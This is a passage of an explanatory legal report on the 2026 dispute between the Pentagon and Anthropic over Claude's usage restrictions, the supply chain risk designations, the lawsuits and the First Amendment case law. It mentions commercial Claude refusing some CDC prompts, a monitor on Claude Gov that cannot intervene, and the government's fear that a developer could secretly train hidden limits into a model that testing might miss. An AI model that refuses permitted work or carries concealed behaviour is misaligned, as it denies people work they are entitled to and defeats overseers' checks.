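# Can governments require AI developers to drop usage restrictions as a condition of a contract?

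## Usage restrictions and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Customers who buy access to a large language model normally have to accept a usage policy, a set of contract terms that forbid certain uses. Each of these terms is a usage restriction. Most attract little attention because few buyers object to terms such as a ban on writing malware. Governments, however, run armies, police forces and intelligence services, and a developer may want to forbid some things that the law permits a government to do.

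A government that dislikes a developer's usage restrictions can ask to replace them with an "all lawful uses" term, which lets it use the model for anything the law allows. In 2025 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, for such a term. (The department now calls itself the Department of War, the name used in the court papers; this report calls it the Pentagon.) Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on national-security grounds, and President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its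 products. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other on the same constitutional claim.

That claim rests on the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. Companies can invoke it too, as the Supreme Court held most famously in *Citizens United* (2010). It restrains only government, so Anthropic would have no constitutional complaint if a bank told it to drop a usage restriction or lose the account. The amendment's text mentions only Congress, but the courts have long applied it to states, counties and cities, so a city police department bargaining over an AI contract must follow the same rule as the Pentagon. In the ruling that Anthropic won, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin took several of her legal tests from suits against much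 smaller bodies, including Arizona's Board of Regents and the commissioners of a Kansas county. All of these doctrines are American law, and Constantin (2026) remarked in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe.

### Government as buyer and government as regulator

Governments deal with companies both as buyers and as regulators, and much of the law on this subject depends on the distinction. As a buyer, a government decides what to purchase, from whom and on what terms, much as any customer does. A state motor-vehicle office acts as a buyer when it chooses one chatbot over another, and so does an army that wants a model with no usage restrictions and goes to another supplier when the first declines. As a regulator, a government uses powers that no customer has, such as passing laws, imposing fines, granting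 and withholding licences, and telling third parties whom they may deal with. Judges often call the buyer's power "contractual power" and the regulator's power "sovereign power".

The First Amendment restricts government less when it buys than when it regulates. In *Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas case, the Supreme Court accepted that a public body's interest in running its operations well carries more weight when it manages its own employees and contractors than when it governs the public. The contractor in that case still kept some First Amendment protection.

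The government acts as a buyer when the Pentagon lets a contract lapse, and it would act as a regulator if it made selling AI with usage restrictions a crime. An order forbidding all military contractors to do any business with one AI company is harder to classify. The order has force because the military buys from these contractors, but it also applies to dealings in which the military buys nothing. The Pentagon issued such an order in 2026, and the parties argued in court over whether it had acted as a buyer or a regulator.

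### Three layers of control

What a model does for its users depends on more than the contract. In her account of the undisputed facts, Judge Lin described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

Developers can restrict how a language model is used through training. After the model learns patterns from massive datasets, its developer trains it further, a process called alignment, so that it follows human intentions and values more reliably. Refusals learned in training are part of the model, so they work on any server without anyone monitoring its use. But training is imprecise. Models sometimes give answers their trainers didn't want, and the risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little human supervision.

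The developer can put real-time safeguards around the model. On commercial Claude, these detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene.

The usage policy relies only on users' agreement not to use Claude for applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", and nothing in the software enforces that agreement.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a separate group of models for national-security users, which it accesses through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. Training shapes these models too, but with different results, because Anthropic tailors them to government work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, was instead using the ordinary commercial model in 2025 when it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix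 the problem. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode in the later litigation, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC had suspected malice or even carelessness.

Very few of the real-time safeguards remain on Claude Gov. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A usage policy did apply, though it was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

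These two limits were therefore purely contractual. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it could not access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. It had no technical means of enforcing the limits and no direct view of how the military used the model. A deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it. If an analyst had used Claude to search the phone records of an entire American city, Anthropic would have learned of it from a newspaper or a whistleblower, if at all, and would then have had the same remedies as any supplier whose contract is broken.

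The Pentagon's explanation of why it was worried about Anthropic changed over time. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, first told the court in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, his second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were focusing on the next version of the model, which they feared Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" before delivering it.

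This fear about training makes sense in principle. A developer that lost the argument over a contract term could train the same limit into its next model without telling anyone, and the customer would have to find it by testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers do test every new Claude model before approving it for operational use, comparing its answers with those of a baseline model and of humans. The government's record did not address whether such tests would catch a deliberately hidden limit.

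### From the $200 million agreement to the ultimatum

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good for some time before the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon used it "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then cleared it to support Top Secret work. In June 2025, Claude received the highest federal cloud-security authorisations for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. In August, the General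 Services Administration, which buys for the civilian government, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches. The two disputed restrictions were in force the whole time, and nobody in the Pentagon had said on record that they posed a security risk.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a provision letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two restrictions from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this correspondence as consistently respectful.

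Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes possible things lawmakers never had in mind when they wrote existing law, so a promise to obey the law would leave a gap. It also thought Claude might gather more about Americans than the person using it intended. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough yet, and a mistake could be grave. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in conducting its operations. The company also held that giving up the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

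On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a strategy memorandum with a passage headed, in part, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It required an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The rule's application to all suppliers helps the government's case against Anthropic, because a uniform purchasing rule is easier to defend as an ordinary buyer's choice than a demand aimed at one critic.

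Both sides also argued their case in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI inside democracies, and on 12 February he gave the *New York Times* an interview on the same theme. News reports, citing people familiar with the talks, described each side's position and quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The emails from these weeks show that both negotiators were unhappy with the press coverage.

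On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, among others. In Heck's account, which went unchallenged in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. The meeting ended with a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on 27 February for Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses".

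Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic did not agree by the deadline, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. The Pentagon also threatened that it might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to declare Anthropic essential and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

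Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a company statement, he accepted that the military, not private firms, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that in a narrow set of cases AI could undermine democratic values, and that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely. He concluded that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

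### The announcements and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military into obeying its terms of service. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon. He also warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

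A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the Pentagon had always held that it needed unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and that the company's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The broadest measure barred contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military, with immediate effect, from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would stop a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

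Within hours, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government-wide AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff in internal messages to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", on the President's instruction. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model. Treasury followed on Monday, 2 March. Also on 27 February, OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei wrote an angry internal memo about it, which a news site published on 4 March.

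On 2 March, after the announcements, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum setting out the Pentagon's reasons. It is the closest thing to a full statement of the government's case from that week. Michael wrote that a manageable business negotiation had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat". According to the memorandum, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon beyond what the law requires. It rose further when the company claimed an approval role in operational decisions, and again when it used the talks for its own public relations and grew "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he wrote, the company's leaders had questioned a use of their technology that the existing contract allowed, and had done so during active military operations. The two courts later disagreed about which of these reasons moved the Pentagon to act.

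Two of the reasons rest on particular incidents. Michael's phrase "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December. According to a later declaration, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to telephone the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander might reasonably find that alarming, but it was also an offer of flexibility, since the limit otherwise allowed no exceptions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. The other incident was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor that supported a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive objected to the task or doubted Claude's competence for it. Amodei told the Pentagon, before any of the measures, that the company had no objection to that use.

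Hegseth signed the two designations, made under separate statutes, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national-security systems because of the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert them. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a broader power to exclude suppliers. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a digest of the appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March.

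Negotiations had continued in the meantime. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile company, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, which he had gone over with the Pentagon's lawyers. He wrote, "I think we are very close here." He apparently attached new contract language and hoped it would work because time was running out, but the two sides did not reach a deal.

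### Two lawsuits, two results

Anthropic had to go to two courts on 9 March because Congress had set different review procedures for the two statutes. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in the federal district court in northern California, and used the same suit to challenge Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

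The company's main constitutional arguments in both courts were that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for protected speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it fair procedure. It also argued that the measures went beyond what the statutes allowed and had no reasoned basis.

Except for the June decision, the dates below come from the California order and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon made that decision in the first days of June.

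| Date (2026) | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both courts | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March | California | Judge Lin issues a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges decline to suspend the Section 4713 designation but speed up the case |
| Early June | Pentagon | The Pentagon reconsiders its designation and upholds it |
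| 27 August | California | Judge Lin grants Anthropic summary judgment (a final ruling without a trial) on most of its claims, including the First Amendment claim |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The panel upholds the Section 4713 designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

For most of the year, Anthropic had one court order in its favour while another designation against it remained in force. The March injunction restored the situation before 27 February. It did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay. Six days later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Pentagon's label therefore stayed in place while the California judge's order still blocked the wider government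 ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

The measures had already cost Anthropic business before the injunction. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the full set of measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut the company's figures, though it pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had gone up.

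Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and it gave government partners access. Ten days later Amodei held talks with senior White House officials that Anthropic described as productive. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around this time.

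In August, Judge Lin ruled against the government on the First Amendment, due process and the lawfulness of the Section 3252 designation. But the judge rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded the President's constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies on a separate statutory claim because they had taken only interim steps against Claude. The judge refused the government's request for a seven-day pause before the permanent injunction took effect.

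Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling did not undo the one in California, because the two courts had reviewed different designations under different statutes and a D.C. Circuit decision does not bind a federal judge in San Francisco. But the courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government's conduct during the same few weeks had violated the First Amendment.

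Two weeks before the ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were rushing to move the military's classified AI work from Anthropic to other systems. Even if Anthropic wins in court, its largest military customer may already have left, and neither court has suggested that it could order the Pentagon to come back.

Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for rehearing en banc, in which all of the D.C. Circuit's active judges would reconsider the three-judge panel's decision. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The full court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels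 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

The government's appeal from the March injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. Both sides had agreed to put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when Judge Lin gave judgment in August. The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September. The Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so a challenge to the August judgment would need a separate notice of appeal.

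## The view that a government may buy on whatever terms it chooses

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can ask for others, and can go elsewhere if the supplier refuses. The view most favourable to the Pentagon is that the government has the same freedom when it buys AI, so a developer that insists on its usage restrictions loses the sale and has no constitutional complaint. The best legal authority for this view is a case about steelworkers' wages.

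### The steelmakers and the minimum wage

In 1936 Congress passed the Public Contracts Act, which required companies selling the federal government more than $10,000 worth of goods to promise that the workers who made them would earn at least the minimum wage prevailing in their "locality", as determined by the Secretary of Labor. Congress left "locality" vague. When the Labor Department considered the steel industry in 1938, the companies asked for localities smaller than a state. An advisory board recommended two for the whole country, and the department, under Secretary Frances Perkins, settled on six. One included Maine, Ohio and Kentucky and had a minimum of 62½ cents an hour.

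Seven producers in that area sued. Their minimum wages had ranged from 53 to about 56 cents, and they feared losing government orders if they had to pay more. Time magazine reported that U.S. Steel, which already paid at least the proposed minimum, had kept quiet. The seven claimed a right to bid without accepting a condition that they believed rested on a misreading of the statute, though they did not claim that the government owed them contracts. The appeals court in Washington agreed and barred officials throughout the government from applying the wage rule to any steel company, including those that had not sued. For more than a year, the government signed steel contracts, worth over $65 million in total, without the wage promise that Congress had required.

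The U.S. Supreme Court ended the suit in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government, like any private business, has the "unrestricted power" to choose whom it deals with and to "fix the terms and conditions" of its purchases. In his view, Congress had only given instructions to its own purchasing agents, and the steelmakers could not sue over a misreading of those instructions. A salesman likewise cannot sue because a company's purchasing manager misread a memo from head office and turned him away. The steelmakers therefore lacked standing, meaning they had no legal right of their own at stake that would let them bring the case.

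The condition in *Perkins* reached further into the sellers' affairs than an "all lawful uses" term does. The Labor Department was telling steel companies what to pay their own workers. The Pentagon's term, on its face, would have left Anthropic to run itself as it liked and would only have stopped it from limiting what the customer did after the sale. Both conditions also applied across an industry. The wage rule bound every steelmaker that wanted a large federal order, and Hegseth's January memorandum covered every company selling AI to the Pentagon. (The Pentagon had first asked Anthropic for the term some months earlier, so the memorandum shows that the rule was general by January, but not that the dispute began as routine.)

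Black also wanted courts to stay out because army and navy orders could not wait while judges argued over the word "locality". He thought people would condemn such interference with a private firm's purchasing as "an intolerable business handicap". The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry in April 2026, when it declined to suspend the designation of Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during an armed conflict.

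But the steelmakers argued that officials had misread a statute, not that the wage condition violated the Constitution. Black reasoned that a company that loses money because of government action has no claim unless the government has also invaded a recognised legal right, and freedom of speech is such a right. Congress has since allowed disappointed bidders to challenge contract awards in court, so even the ruling on standing matters less than it did. In *Umbehr*, 56 years later, the justices gave contractors some First Amendment protection. *Perkins* remains good authority that the government starts with a buyer's ordinary freedom, but it offers little guidance on where the First Amendment limits that freedom, because nobody in the case raised the question.

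### Who decides during an operation

Apart from its legal freedom to set terms, the Pentagon had practical reasons for wanting this one so badly. The first is that nobody can list in advance every task an army will want from a general-purpose language model. The buyer of a missile knows roughly what it will do, but a language model can summarise intercepted messages, write software and plan the movement of supplies. A usage restriction written in peacetime will therefore have to be applied to cases its drafters did not imagine.

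Both of Anthropic's limits are unclear in some cases. If analysts looking for a foreign spy network search travel records that include millions of Americans, one lawyer might call that mass surveillance of Americans, and another might call it ordinary foreign intelligence work. A ship's defences might also have to fire on incoming drones, some with crewed boats behind them, faster than a sailor can approve each shot. Careful drafting would settle some of these cases in advance, though probably not all.

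On this view, a usage restriction can act as a veto even though Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not switch it off. An officer who misjudges the limit puts someone in breach of contract, perhaps the partner company that supplied the model and accepted Anthropic's policy. The developer could then refuse to supply the next model. A cautious officer will therefore ask first or not act, and either way the company has influenced a military operation that the law allowed.

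Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, the day after Judge Lin's judgment. Thayer argued that a supplier's power to withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it can create operational risk, even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it can't reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

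This is a better argument than the Pentagon's first one, Michael's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle. That claim failed once the company showed that it had no access to deployed models. The same evidence doesn't affect Thayer's argument, which concerns the contract and not the software. But few others in the litigation have been persuaded by it. In the D.C. Circuit, the institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government, while more than a dozen supported Anthropic. Anthropic's supporters there included former secretaries of the military services.

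The Pentagon's best evidence of a veto is the meeting of 4 December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders wanted a telephone call before any exception to one of the limits. Michael's memorandum described this as an approval role that would bring "significant operational risk". The arrangement is consistent with Amodei's public statement that the company had never tried to limit the military's use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner", because an exception granted by telephone, though ad hoc, only permits more use.

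A commander could still prefer the flat ban, because planners who know a tool is unavailable for a task can arrange another one beforehand. If a phone call might make the tool available, they may be tempted to rely on it, and then the decision falls to a company employee who cannot see the operation, has minutes to answer, and is outside the chain of command. So Michael had reason to dislike the proposal. But Judge Lin found no evidence of any wider demand for control, and the Pentagon could have rejected the telephone arrangement without rejecting the limits.

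The last part of the argument is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use AI. Voters choose the President, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that funds them and writes the laws they must obey, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth wrote in his post of 27 February that the President and the people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". If surveillance law has fallen behind what AI can do, as Anthropic believes, Congress can change it. A contract term can have the same effect without a vote, and the next supplier may have different values. It might forbid the use of its model to arm a particular ally or to guard a border, and many people who like Anthropic's two limits would object to those.

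Amodei conceded much of this. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, which looks more like a manufacturer's warning than an attempt to make policy. That defence works less well for surveillance, because part of the company's objection there was that the law was inadequate.

The accountability argument also has a weakness. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the executive branch's lawyers will usually be the first to decide what counts as lawful, often in secret, and voters cannot hold officials to account for a programme they have never heard of. The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either of the restricted purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. That could be a reason to accept the limits, since they would not interfere with its plans. The Pentagon's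 defenders say the department was objecting to a company having the last word, whatever the subject.

### The conceded right to stop buying

Whether or not the veto argument succeeds, everyone in the dispute accepts that the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude and find a supplier that would agree to its terms. Anthropic offered to help with the move. The judgment against the government describes the Pentagon as "undisputedly" free to select the AI vendor of its choice. Anthropic's suit challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the formal designation, but not the January memorandum. Neither court has forbidden the Pentagon to require an "any lawful use" provision from every AI company it deals with.

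The government's freedom as a buyer also extends, to some extent, to the work of its other suppliers. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that the Section 3252 designation still let contractors use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national-security system. If the Pentagon did not want Claude used for that software, the government's lawyers added, it would have to give that instruction under some other authority.

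*Perkins* supports an instruction of this kind, because the wage promise also governed how suppliers made the goods. But the promise covered only the people who made what the government was buying, which suggests a limit on such instructions. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic went further, covering everything a contractor did for anyone. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban, and asked the court to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally.

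Judge Lin refused, citing *Perkins*. Because the Pentagon has such wide freedom to choose its contractors, it could enforce an unlawful ban without announcing a penalty, by no longer hiring companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. That freedom gives suppliers more reason to take its threats seriously. The judge concluded that the ban had real legal consequences and that a court could review it.

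Some of what the Pentagon did has no parallel in private buying. Black compared the government to an ordinary customer, but an ordinary customer cannot make an unwilling company sell. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to do that. After announcing the designation, he also declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. Congress has given the government some powers of compulsion for national defence, and they may be lawful in the right case, but a buyer's freedom to choose its suppliers does not justify them.

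Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the Pentagon could have wound down Anthropic's work through ordinary procurement channels but instead chose a rarely used statute. The government argued that its ordinary powers would not keep Anthropic out of the work as a subcontractor. Judge Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem, and that the normal purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with firms the government has excluded. But those rules make an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, and a standard AI model might qualify, so the government's concern may have been valid.

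### Customary licences and two years of use

For decades the federal government, like other buyers of commercial software, has rarely written its own terms. Section 12.212 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has required agencies to acquire commercial software under the licences "customarily provided to the public", as long as those licences are consistent with federal law and otherwise meet the government's needs. An overhaul of the regulation that began in 2025 may have changed the wording. The policy is reasonable because the government gets better software faster if it does not make every company negotiate a special licence.

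The rule weakens the suggestion that Anthropic acted outrageously by attaching conditions to its product. Software licences commonly limit how the software may be used, and a government that buys on the seller's customary terms will sometimes accept such limits.

The rule is much weaker as a legal argument for Anthropic. The agency decides what it needs, and an agency that says it needs a model for every lawful purpose has largely taken itself outside the rule. Claude Gov also fits the rule poorly, because the public cannot buy that model and the usage policy that the Pentagon's partners had accepted was already looser than the commercial one. Another difficulty is that the rule is an instruction from the government to its own buyers, which is how Black described the wage law in *Perkins*. A modern company has ways to challenge a purchasing decision that the steelmakers lacked, but to win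 it would have to show that the Pentagon had misjudged its own requirements, and judges are usually reluctant to decide what the military needs.

The Pentagon has more trouble explaining its history with Anthropic. The two limits had been in force for two years, by Judge Lin's count, and outside the talks about them Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. If the limits had endangered operations, somebody would probably have complained before the autumn of 2025.

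The government can argue that circumstances changed, because offering a model on GenAI.mil is different from supplying it to a few national-security users and, by the Pentagon's account, active military operations had made any doubt about a supplier more serious. These are fair points, and a customer may always decide that terms it once accepted no longer suit it. Under *Perkins*, the government need not even give a reason. The two quiet years are therefore strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic's limits were an intolerable danger, but they hardly weaken the claim that the Pentagon could refuse to renew them.

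At oral argument in California, the government's lawyer was asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. According to Judge Lin's order, the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or a no and did not want to give up the argument for some future case. Taken literally, Black's word "unrestricted" would allow such a termination, but Judge Lin thought that earlier decisions had already ruled out that answer.

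## The view that a government may decline to buy but may not punish a critic

Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but she ruled against it because she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Her ruling draws on Supreme Court cases about people who had no right to keep a public job or contract and lost it after speaking out. Under those cases, a government may end such an arrangement for almost any reason, or for none, but not to punish protected speech. People can hold this view without thinking that Anthropic's two limits were wise or that the Pentagon had to accept them.

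### Teachers who criticised their employers

American courts once gave public employees no such protection. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, wrote in 1892 that a policeman was free to talk politics but had "no constitutional right to be a policeman". On that reasoning, a public job is a favour, and anyone who accepts it accepts its conditions. Similarly, the steelmakers in *Perkins* lost because they could not show any right to a government order.

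By the 1960s the Supreme Court had given up Holmes's reasoning for public employees, and *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) replaced it with a balancing test. An Illinois school board had dismissed Marvin Pickering, a high-school teacher, for writing a letter to a local newspaper that criticised how the board raised and spent money. The board argued that the letter had stirred up controversy and harmed discipline, but it produced no evidence that the letter had affected the schools. The Court ruled for Pickering after weighing a teacher's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the state's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. Judges still use this test, and an employer can win when the speech disrupts the work.

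Robert Sindermann lost his job when his contract expired, not through dismissal as Pickering had. He had taught in Texas state colleges for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts, when he became president of a teachers' association and missed some classes to testify before the state legislature. He also backed a campaign to turn Odessa into a four-year college, which its regents opposed, and a newspaper advertisement attacking the regents appeared under his name. In May 1969 the regents let his contract lapse without a hearing or official reasons, though they issued a press release accusing him of insubordination.

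A trial judge threw out Sindermann's suit because the contract had expired and the college had no tenure system. In the Supreme Court's *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), Justice Potter Stewart wrote that this made no difference to the free-speech claim. A government can refuse someone a benefit for many reasons, but not "on a basis that infringes his constitutionally protected interests". Otherwise officials could withhold benefits to silence people they had no power to silence directly. Stewart noted that the justices had already applied the principle to tax exemptions, unemployment pay and welfare. The ruling gave Sindermann the chance to prove that he had lost his job because of his criticism and not the missed classes.

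Officials often have several motives at once, a problem the justices addressed in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board declined to rehire an untenured teacher who had called a radio station about a memorandum on how teachers should dress. The board also complained that he had made obscene gestures at pupils. The lower courts ruled for the teacher because the call had played a part in the decision. The justices thought this went too far, since a teacher with a poor record could then keep his job by making such a call before the board decided. They wanted to leave him "in no worse a position" than if he had kept quiet, but no better.

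They therefore divided the burden of proof. The teacher must show that the speech was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor in the decision. The school can then escape liability by showing that it would have made the same decision without the speech. An article from the State Bar of Michigan (2005) described this defence as proof that the school *could* have made the same decision, which is much easier to show, because nearly every employer could have found some lawful reason to let someone go. Judge Lin's August judgment in the Northern District of California quoted Ninth Circuit judges who had corrected "could" to "would".

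### The rubbish haulier of Wabaunsee County

Keen Umbehr, whose case extended these rules to companies that sell to government, began collecting rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, in 1981. Under the contract they renegotiated in 1985, each of the county's seven cities could choose him as its only haulier at a set price, and six did. The contract renewed automatically every year unless one side gave 60 days' notice.

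Starting in 1989, Umbehr criticized the county's commissioners at their meetings, in letters to newspapers, and in a column called "My Perspective". He objected to rising landfill charges, the cost of copying public records, closed meetings, and the use of county equipment on a private job. Some of his complaints were justified. The commissioners admitted in a consent decree that they had broken the state's open-meetings law, and one of them acknowledged that the figures behind a new landfill rate were "a shot in the dark". The state attorney general found loose accounting in the county's administration but no misconduct by any commissioner.

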